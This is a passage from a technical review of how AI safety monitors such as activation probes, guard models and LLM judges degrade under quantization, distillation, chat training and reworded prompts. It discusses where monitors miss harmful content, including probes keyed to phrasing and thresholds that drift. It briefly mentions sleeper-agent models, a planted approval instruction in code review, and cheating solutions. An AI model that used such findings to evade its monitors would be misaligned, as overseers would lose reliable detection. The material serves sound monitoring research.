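Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a guard model that Meta made small enough to run on a phone, stores its weights in 4 bits. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, give the rounding rule. It takes the weights θ in groups of 256 and replaces each one with

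Q(θ) = s · clip(round(θ/s), −8, 7), where s = max|θ| / 7.5.

The step s is the gap between neighbouring values that a rounded weight can take, and max|θ| is the size of the largest weight in the group. Clipping limits the whole number to the sixteen values from −8 to 7, as many as 4 bits can encode. If the largest weight is 0.75, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is then 3.4 steps, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.30.

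One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.5, the step would be 0.2, and 0.34 would become 0.40. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, so the step is about 17 times finer than with 4 bits. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded Gemma-2-2B by a similar rule and found an average error of about 21% of the weights' size at 4 bits and 1.2% at 8 bits.

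Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so its error is the sum of the weights' rounding errors, each multiplied by its input. With a step of 0.1, no single rounding error exceeds 0.05. Rounding raises some weights and lowers others, so the errors partly cancel. If 256 inputs all equal 1 and the errors are independent, the output is typically wrong by about 0.46 (0.1/√12 for each weight, times √256). If every error were 0.05 with the same sign, it would be wrong by 12.8.

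By the probe's layer, these errors have changed the activations from a to a + δ. This adds w·δ to the probe's score, which is w·a + b before σ turns it into a probability. The shift is again a sum of many small terms with mixed signs, and it is usually small compared with the gap between the scores of clearly good and clearly bad cases.

Rounding can still reverse a verdict when the score was close to the threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1.645 caught 64% of bad cases. If rounding adds a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score, a bad case that scored 1.70 has about a 29% chance of falling below the threshold, while one that scored 2.60 has practically none. About 3% of bad cases change verdict, roughly half of them in each direction, so recall stays near 64%. AUC falls by only 0.001, so a near-zero change in AUC does not rule out a fair number of changed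 verdicts.

If rounding also shifts all the scores in the same direction, the flips no longer cancel out. Raising every score by 0.1 would increase the false-positive rate from 5% to 6.1%.

### Readouts that 4-bit rounding moved

Two studies tested how rounding the weights affects a readout that needs no labelled training prompts. The readout uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a layer's activations which words the model is disposed to say later. The lens multiplies the activations by a matrix that records how small changes at that layer alter the final layer on average, then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers apply the lens at the end of the prompt, before the model replies. At each layer, they take the 100 highest-scoring tokens and count how many are on a fixed list of safety words, such as words for risk or refusal. AUC measures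 how well the total count across layers separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with alarming wording.

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) compared number formats on models of different sizes. The table shows results for the chat-tuned models, with the standard deviation across repeated fits of the lens.

| Model | AUC at full precision | AUC at fp16 | AUC at NF4 (4-bit) |
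|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.581 ± 0.109 | 0.497 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.564 ± 0.032 | 0.543 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.790 ± 0.018 | 0.796 | 0.740 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.965 ± 0.007 (16-bit) | not run | 0.961 |

Mosafer concludes that fp16 changes scores by no more than noise, while NF4 changes the scores of several small models by more than that, raising some and lowering others. The rise in SmolLM2-135M is weak evidence for this, because it is no larger than the fall under fp16, which Mosafer counts as noise, and is smaller than the spread between fits. The fall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is more convincing, at about four times the spread, but that readout was already too close to chance to rely on. On the 9-billion-parameter model, where the readout worked well, 4-bit rounding lowered the score by 0.004.

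*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) found much the same on six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. INT8 changed no model's AUC by more than 0.011. Under 4-bit rounding, four models moved by 0.006 or less, but the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 0.895 to about 0.854. A version of Qwen3-4B altered to remove its ability to refuse rose from 0.593 to about 0.679. The paper suggests that the removal depended on a precise edit to the weights, and that rounding partly erased this edit. Mosafer saw a similar rise in another altered model, from 0.293 to 0.392.

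Unlike Duan, who kept the probes frozen, Prosvirnin and colleagues fitted a new lens for each number format. Their results therefore describe what remains readable in the rounded model. A lens fitted to the original weights might do worse on the rounded ones.

### Damage that perplexity misses

Developers usually accept a quantized model if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stays about the same. Duan's feature study tested whether stable perplexity also means that what researchers read from the activations is preserved. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept.

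Duan kept the autoencoder fixed, ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original and rounded versions of Gemma-2-2B, and correlated each feature's values between the two. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
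| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features degraded. When Duan gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, although about half the features had not survived at that precision. The improvement in perplexity warrants some caution because, even with the longer context and no rounding, perplexity was 46, which is very high for a model of this size. The loss of features does not depend on the perplexity measurement.

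The last row seems to conflict with Duan's probe benchmark, in which NF4 barely affected probes on the chat version of the same model. The rounding method probably explains part of the difference. The feature study used a single step size for all of an output's weights, which is cruder than NF4, and few developers would deploy a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%. Probes also have an advantage over single features, because a probe combines all the activations and only has to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, whereas a weak feature can be lost in the rounding error. At 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

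A monitor that depends on one or two weak features is therefore likely to be more fragile than a probe on the full activations. Duan did not test any monitors in this study, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Probes trained on the quantized model

An operator who will only run the 4-bit model can avoid the transfer problem by training the probe on that model. Aiersilan (2026) did this in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, training probes to detect false answers in three NF4 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the four datasets paired true and false answers to the same prompts. At the best layer, linear probes reached AUCs between 0.904 and 1.000.

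This result shows that a 4-bit model can carry a strong, linearly readable signal. It doesn't show whether a probe trained at full precision and then frozen would still work on the quantized model, because training and testing both used quantized activations. There was also no full-precision baseline, so we can't tell how much rounding weakened the signal.

The probes' scores are probably a little too high, since each is the best score from about 30 layers on a test set of around 80 items. The answers also came from the datasets rather than from the models, so the probes may be worse at catching false answers that a model writes itself.

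### Rounding the monitor's own weights

Operators may also quantize a text monitor itself. Meta's 2024 guard model is the best-documented case, though it is now old. Meta used quantization-aware training, in which the network computes its answer with rounded weights at each step, so the training loss includes the harm from rounding. Training then updates an unrounded copy of the weights.

A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so training has no slope to follow. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, computes the correction as if rounding had left the weight unchanged. In the example above, the network computes with 0.30 while the stored weight is 0.34. If a few corrections raise the stored weight to 0.36, the network computes with 0.40 instead. Over many steps, the weights settle at values whose rounded versions work well together.

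Fedorov and colleagues compared the result with the larger Llama Guard 3-1B. In English, F1 (a combined measure of recall and the share of flags that are correct) rose from 0.899 to 0.904, and the false-positive rate fell from 9.0% to 8.4%. Across the other eight languages, F1 fell in four and the false-positive rate rose in six, including French (from 1.2% to 7.2%) and German (from 6.0% to 13.5%). Fedorov and colleagues claim in their introduction that both measures improved in five of the eight, but in their own table the false-positive rate did not fall in any of them.

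Not all of this can be attributed to rounding, because Meta also removed a quarter of the model's layers, narrowed the rest, and trained the model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter guard. The paper does not give the accuracy with quantization alone.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested general-purpose models on labelling online comments as toxic or not, before and after five kinds of quantization. Its combined AUC gives extra weight to comments that mention particular social groups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.741 before quantization and at least 0.734 after all five kinds, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.744 before and at least 0.736 after. Gemma-7B dropped from 0.490 to 0.417 under AWQ, but its score was already near chance before quantization. These models are not dedicated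 guards, and the test did not use a fixed threshold.

Quantizing a judge together with the model it grades can hide a drop in answer quality. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, had models answer medical questions and then grade their own answers. Under 4-bit GPTQ, one clinical model's score rose by 9.3%. Twagirayezu and Mitra do not believe the answers improved, since rounding may have made the grader more lenient. Keeping the judge at a fixed precision would distinguish better answers from more lenient grading.

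A judge's numerical precision can also change without its operator choosing to change it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that some services route requests for one model name to several providers, which may run the model at different quantizations. The paper therefore fixes the provider as well as the model, turns off automatic fallback, and discards any answer from another provider.

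### The same monitor on a model that behaves differently

Even a monitor that rounding doesn't affect may produce different alerts, because the quantized model may misbehave more or less often. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated Llama-3.1-8B's replies to 1,067 difficult safety questions. They judged 7.36% of replies unsafe at 16 bits, 7.77% at 4 bits and 13.45% at 2 bits.

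The table applies those rates to 10,000 replies checked by an output classifier with 64% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Every reply not rated unsafe counts as good.

| Model version | Unsafe replies | Alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Unsafe replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 736 | 934 | 50% | 265 |
| 4-bit | 777 | 958 | 52% | 280 |
| 2-bit | 1,345 | 1,294 | 67% | 484 |

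At 2 bits the alerts become more reliable while the number of missed replies nearly doubles. An operator who judged the monitor by the share of correct alerts would think it had improved. (The 2-bit model also produced gibberish or repetition in 6% of its replies, and a real classifier might not treat those as harmless.)

The difference between 16 and 4 bits is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,067 questions. But in Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, 4-bit GPTQ cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, so the model answered about 30 more of the 450 requests. It lost only 1 to 2% of its accuracy on medical exam questions, so an ordinary quality check would not have detected the change. Their 8-bit models mostly behaved like the originals. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also reports more deception and more compliance with unsafe requests at 4 bits, although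 the model still followed instructions coherently.

The number of bits alone does not predict the effect. Of the 4-bit methods that Kharinaev and colleagues tested, QUIK left Llama about as safe as before but reduced Mistral 7B's safety the most, from 85% safe replies to 76%. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time with the 4-bit format NF4 and 35.2% of the time with FP4, another 4-bit format.

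The effect also varies with the request's language. Al Hakim and colleagues found that GPTQ left Qwen-2.5-7B's share of safe replies at 87% in English but lowered it from 81% to 74% in Korean and from 81% to 72% in Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell further in both languages, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also collapsed, so quantization may simply have broken the model.

Some tests found no change. *Attestable Audits* (2025) counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500 at 2, 4 and 8 bits, numbers so low that the test could have missed a large relative increase. Prosvirnin and colleagues used a lens to show that words of compliance had shifted towards harmful prompts in three Qwen models at 4 bits, and they call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models. Yet the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of their six models.

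The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) counted them both by matching set phrases and by asking a judge model, and the two rates differed by 65 percentage points on a 4-bit Mistral 7B. Twagirayezu and Mitra counted refusals by keyword, so part of the fall they report could be a change in how the quantized model words its refusals.

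## Probes carried from a base model to its distilled and chat versions

Developers usually train a base model further before deploying it, either by turning it into a chat model or by distilling a stronger reasoning model into it. This training usually uses far more data than the small LoRA fine-tunes described earlier. If a probe trained on the base model still worked on these successors, developers would not have to collect labelled prompts and train a new probe for each release.

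Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested probes on models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then pursue a dangerous hidden goal. Probes built from generic contrasts, such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked about doing something dangerous, reached AUCs above 0.99. The same probe directions worked across models with different hidden goals if those models shared a base model, but not across different base models.

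Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained probes on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B and applied them to the chat versions. The probes predicted the numbers a model would give for things that chat models usually refuse to estimate, such as the average IQ in an occupation. They compared these predictions with the chat models' answers to prompts designed to get around refusals. For many attributes, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. For others it did much worse, especially with political figures and invented names. These probes estimate quantities, so the result provides little evidence about whether a harm detector trained on a base model would still work on a chat model.

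In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos tested harm-detecting probes from base models on the distilled and chat versions of those models. The probes ranked prompts about as well on these versions as on the base models, but their thresholds were much less reliable.

### Four base models and eight successors

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each one, Tsatsos used its developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled. DeepSeek made the distilled models without reinforcement learning, by training each base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its much larger model R1.

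In this kind of distillation, the student starts from the base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so the layers match and a frozen probe needs no conversion. The probe was trained on the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on the teacher, R1, would work on the student.

The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe and unsafe ones share the same alarming words. Tsatsos sorted them into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and the unsafe prompts written to resemble them. He then trained a probe on seven groups and scored it on the eighth. This test is harder than a random split because the probe has never seen that type of prompt.

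Each probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The layer was chosen in a separate search over the seven training groups. The models received the prompts as raw text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message, so a base model and its successors processed identical tokens. The probe was applied to the successor unchanged, and it still rescaled each activation using the base model's means and standard deviations.

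### What happened to the ranking

The table gives AUCs on XSTest. A "new" probe is one trained on the successor itself.

| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled, frozen probe | Distilled, new probe | Chat, frozen probe | Chat, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
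| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' average AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the largest loss was well below the 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop. But for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045. The true uncertainty is larger than this interval, because any two of the eight tests share six of their seven training groups.

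Better evidence comes from a second set of prompts that the probes had never seen. It contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. Changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, and AUC rose for all four chat models. The largest loss was on the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, with an interval of only −0.026 to −0.003.

The probes were much weaker on OR-Bench, however, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models. The Llama probe got no worse after distillation, but its base AUC of 0.669 was already below 0.70, which Duan treats as an operational failure.

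Comparing the frozen probe only with its old score also understates the performance lost by reusing it instead of training a new one. Harmful prompts became easier to separate in all eight successors, so a new probe could perform better. On XSTest, the new probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the frozen ones. On OR-Bench, the gap reached 0.06 for two of the chat models, but the frozen probe scored higher on the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 0.763 against 0.735.

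These results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the frozen probes on checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone from three of the base models, and on one of several such checkpoints from the fourth. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the training had barely changed the models' activations. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

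### Why a rotation need not break a probe

Tsatsos measured how distillation and chat training moved the activations by tracking the safety direction, which points from a model's average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees under distillation and by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees under chat training. A frozen probe could still work despite these rotations.

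Part of the reason is that most movement in the activations doesn't affect a probe's score. When training shifts a prompt's activations by v, the score changes by w·v, where w is the probe's weights, just as it does with rounding errors. Any part of v perpendicular to w has no effect. The models here have between 3,584 and 5,120 activations per layer, so the activations can move in many directions without changing the score.

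Even a rotation that does reach the score costs less than one might expect. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round Gaussian clouds, with standard deviation σ in every direction (here σ is a spread, not the probe's function) and with means d′σ apart. A probe pointing straight from one mean to the other gives unsafe prompts scores that are d′σ higher on average. The difference between one unsafe score and one safe score then has mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, so

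AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now let training rotate the line between the means by an angle θ without changing its length. Along the probe's old direction the means are only d′σ cos θ apart, while the spread is the same as before, so

AUC after rotation = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2).

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81. A rotation of 30 degrees keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of this separation, which lowers the AUC to about 0.87. A rotation of 60 degrees, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, keeps half. Small rotations reduce the separation very little because the cosine falls slowly at first.

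For each distilled model, the next table uses the formula to predict the AUC of a probe misaligned by the measured angle. The calculation starts from the new probe's AUC, which shows how separable the classes are in that model.

| Distilled from | Rotation | New probe | Frozen probe, predicted | Frozen probe, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
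| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

All four frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, measured by d′, which is more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, but rightly treats the pattern as exploratory. Only the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is clearly above the prediction on its own. Among the chat models, two probes kept more separation than predicted and two kept less.

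The formula also allows a probe to keep its old score even when the safety direction rotates. Say the clouds were 2 standard deviations apart, and training leaves that gap alone but adds a gap of 1.15 in a new direction at right angles to the probe. The safety direction has rotated by 30 degrees. A new probe would reach an AUC of 0.95, while the old one would stay at 0.92 because it keeps 87% of a larger separation. The chat models' results roughly fit this pattern, with better new probes and frozen probes that held steady or improved, but nobody has checked whether this is what happened inside the models.

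Rotations of this size are ordinary. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three separated prompts that began with "How", that had a capitalised word after the first, or that were longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all the directions from the 35 splits in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction every time.

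The angle therefore doesn't show that distillation has disturbed the model's representation of harm in particular. It also doesn't predict the loss in AUC. The distilled models rotated by more than 30 degrees, but their AUC changed by at most 0.011 in either direction. The largest change, a gain of 0.027, came with a rotation of only 17 degrees. An auditor has to measure a probe's accuracy to know whether it still works.

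### Thresholds and unfamiliar prompts

A logistic regression has a natural threshold at a score of zero, where it assigns equal probability to a prompt being safe or unsafe. Tsatsos applied this threshold to OR-Bench and to 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Share of prompts flagged by the base model's probe | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
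| Toxic | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Harmless but sounds harmful | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Ordinary instructions | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

Blocking everything that scores above zero would barely affect most users, but would reject about a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

After distillation, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, compared with 29% to 42% before. The prompts were identical, so the change in model must be responsible. Shire and Kim also saw an increase when base models became chat models.

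Another threshold failed even though the model stayed the same. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Some of this gap probably arose because the probes had already trained on all 450 XSTest prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 examples so closely that it gives them more extreme scores than new prompts. A threshold based on those scores will be too high, and the lower zero threshold did catch 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts. Setting the threshold on prompts the probe hasn't trained on, ideally from the operator's own traffic, avoids this problem.

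Tsatsos also compared the probes with a text-only classifier to test how much they detect beyond the words of a prompt. The classifier, again a logistic regression, uses only how often each word or short string of characters occurs. Its best version, using strings of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Prompt length alone scored 0.508, no better than chance.

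On OR-Bench the same classifier fell to 0.640, but the probes fell further, which cut their lead to 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, in the order of the table above. For Llama the two intervals overlap. Together with the false alarms, this suggests that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Such a crude cue might also transfer unusually easily to a successor, since every version of a model has to represent the words it reads, but the experiment didn't separate it from the rest of what the probes detect.

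### Why LoRA looked more damaging

In Duan's benchmark, LoRA caused a big drop in 43% of cases. The distilled and chat versions here had much heavier training, yet the probes kept their AUC on them, though the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the change | Base model | Chat model |
| Change | Distillation or full chat training | LoRA and QLoRA adapters |
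| Prompts | Raw text | Chat format |
| Activations read | Average over the last 8 tokens | Last token |
| Layer | Chosen on training prompts | Six fixed layers, all counted |
| Result reported | Average change over eight tests | Share of probes that lost 0.05 or more |

The choice of task explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Duan's 43% figure covers four monitoring tasks, and the probes trained on XSTest were the most stable and rarely had a big drop. On comparable tasks, the two studies' results are fairly close.

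That can't be the whole explanation, because Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and found much larger losses after fine-tuning chat models on at most 512 examples. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, since DeepSeek used well over a thousand times as many examples and the losses were smaller.

A lucky choice of layer does not explain the small losses Tsatsos found. When Tsatsos repeated the test at every layer with a simpler probe that scores prompts along the safety direction, the largest loss was 0.030. The original probes, used at one fixed layer per model family, gave changes of −0.019 to +0.027. (The paper's text gives the largest fixed-layer loss as 0.013, but its table shows 0.019 for Llama.) Layer choice may still matter in Duan's benchmark, where the worst losses clustered at particular layers.

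Averaging hides some large drops. In the fixed-layer test, the distilled Llama's average loss of 0.019 included a loss of 0.125 on prompts about historical events and one of 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Duan would have counted both as big drops, and that count would have made the model look worse than its average does. Each topic's test used only 50 to 75 prompts, so some of the variation is noise.

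The effect of pooling and chat format is conjecture. In chat format, the last token usually belongs to the formatting around the user's message, just before the reply begins. Training a model to refuse changes what it does at that point, so activations there could plausibly change more than the average activation over the words of the request. A small check by Duan shows that position can matter, since across 12 cells, probes that read the model's reply lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. But neither study compared raw text with chat format, or one token with eight, on the same updated model.

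The way the researchers divided the prompts may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this explanation. Bakker and Louizos drew their training and test prompts from the same 18 XSTest categories, so a probe could gain accuracy from features specific to one category. Fine-tuning may displace such narrow features most easily. Tsatsos always tested probes on categories they hadn't been trained on, so these features couldn't help them, and the probes started from lower AUCs.

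Starting from a base model may help too. Shire and Kim's probes also kept their AUC when a base model became a chat model, so two separate studies agree on that step. A developer who then fine-tunes the chat model on a few hundred refusals is in the situation that Duan and Bakker and Louizos studied, and shouldn't count on the same stability.

### Successors with a different architecture

An ordinary frozen probe does not fit a distilled student with fewer layers or shorter activation vectors. The anchored probes of Bakker and Louizos, which read a prompt's angles to a set of fixed reference prompts, avoid this problem. Each angle is

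arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where u holds the activations for the new text and v those for one reference prompt, joined together across all layers. With 600 reference prompts, every model yields 600 angles, whatever its size. Moving the probe to another model requires running the reference prompts through that model once, and no labels.

The test covered six chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The probes predicted whether Llama Guard would label the model's own reply unsafe. On prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, the average AUC was 0.949 for probes trained on the same model and 0.864 for probes carried over from another. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. The probe to carry over was chosen by testing the candidates on the other models for which labels were available.

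Results on models from other families were less consistent. On Toxic-chat, the carried probes reached an AUC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUC did. In a related test, carried probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present in its activations even though the carried probe couldn't use it.

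Ordinary probes transfer much less well between unrelated models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same activation length, yet ordinary probes carried from one to the other performed at chance on this task. Tsatsos's probes presumably transferred because each successor had inherited its base model's weights. Bakker and Louizos did not study distillation as such, so their averages don't show how well an anchored probe would transfer to a smaller distilled model.

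### Reading the transcript with a separate model

An operator could also avoid moving the probe by keeping it on a second, fixed model that reads the monitored model's transcripts. An update to the monitored model could then affect the probe only by changing the text, as with an output classifier. *A False Average* (2026) gives some evidence that such a probe can work. Probes on two models distinguished cheating solutions with reworded reasoning from legitimate ones with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98, while the models' own stated verdicts reached only 0.57 and 0.69.

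The drawback is that the probe no longer has access to the activations that produced the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much those activations help a monitor. They asked four models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint giving the user's opinion. Whenever a model agreed with the hint, a monitor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small LoRA adapter that switched on only after the conversation ended, read the model's stored computations and answered yes or no.

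One monitor was trained on the original computations, and others were trained on altered versions of the same conversation, fed back through the same model. One version packed the whole conversation into a single message, one added an opening instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay, and one paraphrased the user's text. The table gives the AUC for each monitor.

| What the monitor read | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
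|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The original computations improved AUC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. In a second task, where an agent reviewed a code change containing a planted instruction to approve it, the advantage was again about 0.01. The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the input would have changed whether the hint mattered.

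In every version Oldfield and colleagues tested, the model that had given the answer also reread it, and they trained a new monitor for each version. Their results therefore don't show that a fixed outside reader would lose only about 0.01. A different model may contain much less information about how readily the answering model follows a hint. The choice of reader should matter less for a question that can be answered from the text alone, such as whether a request is harmful, but that is also a guess.

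Keeping the reader model fixed wouldn't fully protect this kind of monitor from updates either. If fine-tuning makes the monitored model less likely to follow hints, the correct verdict on the same conversation may change. A monitor trained on the old model's behaviour would then be out of date, even though the reader's activations are unchanged. A separate reader also loses much of the compute saving that a probe offers, because the operator has to run a second model over every transcript.

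## Probes when the wording or language of the text changes

A probe can lose accuracy even when the model stays the same, because users reword their requests, write in other languages or paste in long documents. Although a probe reads activations and not words, its training examples largely determine whether it responds to a text's meaning.

### How a probe comes to depend on wording

Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set is a question and every harmless one is a command. A probe can then separate the training examples perfectly by using harmfulness, grammar or a mixture of both.

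Training favours whichever difference is larger in the activations. Say harmfulness moves the activations by 1 unit in one direction, and the question form moves them by 3 units in another. With weights w₁ and w₂ on these directions, harmful training prompts outscore harmless ones by

w₁ + 3w₂.

Regularization keeps the weights small. Of the weights that produce a given gap, the smallest (lowest w₁² + w₂²) have w₂ = 3w₁. The gap is then w₁ + 9w₁, so 90% of it comes from grammar. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the probe flags harmless questions and passes harmful commands, yet it makes no mistakes on a test set built like the training set.

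Researchers can check whether a probe relies only on particular words by training a second classifier on word counts alone. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may still detect something beyond words, but its results on that test set aren't evidence that it does. Researchers can also delete the most indicative words and run the probe on the remaining text, or rewrite prompts so that wording no longer correlates with meaning.

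### Probes for malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven chat models (4 to 72 billion parameters), taken at the prompt's last token. Each training set combined one public collection of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

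On other collections, the probes missed most malicious prompts. Wang and colleagues trained them on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes then caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Both benchmarks consist mostly of commands, as Alpaca does, so the probes may have learned something close to the grammar rule in the example. All these figures use a fixed threshold, so they don't show how many more harmful prompts the probes would have caught with a new one.

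The word-count baseline was a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often each word or short run of words occurs in malicious and benign prompts. Its accuracy within the original collections was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, so high accuracy on those collections is weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

Wang and colleagues then separated the effect of phrasing from that of meaning. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread" and the correct verdict changed from "flag" to "pass". Next, GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, which left the correct verdict at "pass".

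| Model | Prompts from | Original harmful prompts caught | Harmless versions flagged, original phrasing | Harmless versions flagged, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
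| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Rewording a harmless request changed the probe's verdict in most cases. A probe that detected harm would have flagged nothing in the last two columns.

Some of the harmless versions were probably strange, since GPT-4o's instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Wang and colleagues reworded only the harmless versions, so the table doesn't show how many paraphrased harmful requests the probes would catch.

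The choice of layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where a model has done almost no processing, probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of prompts from the original collections. This suggests that the collections differ in very simple ways.

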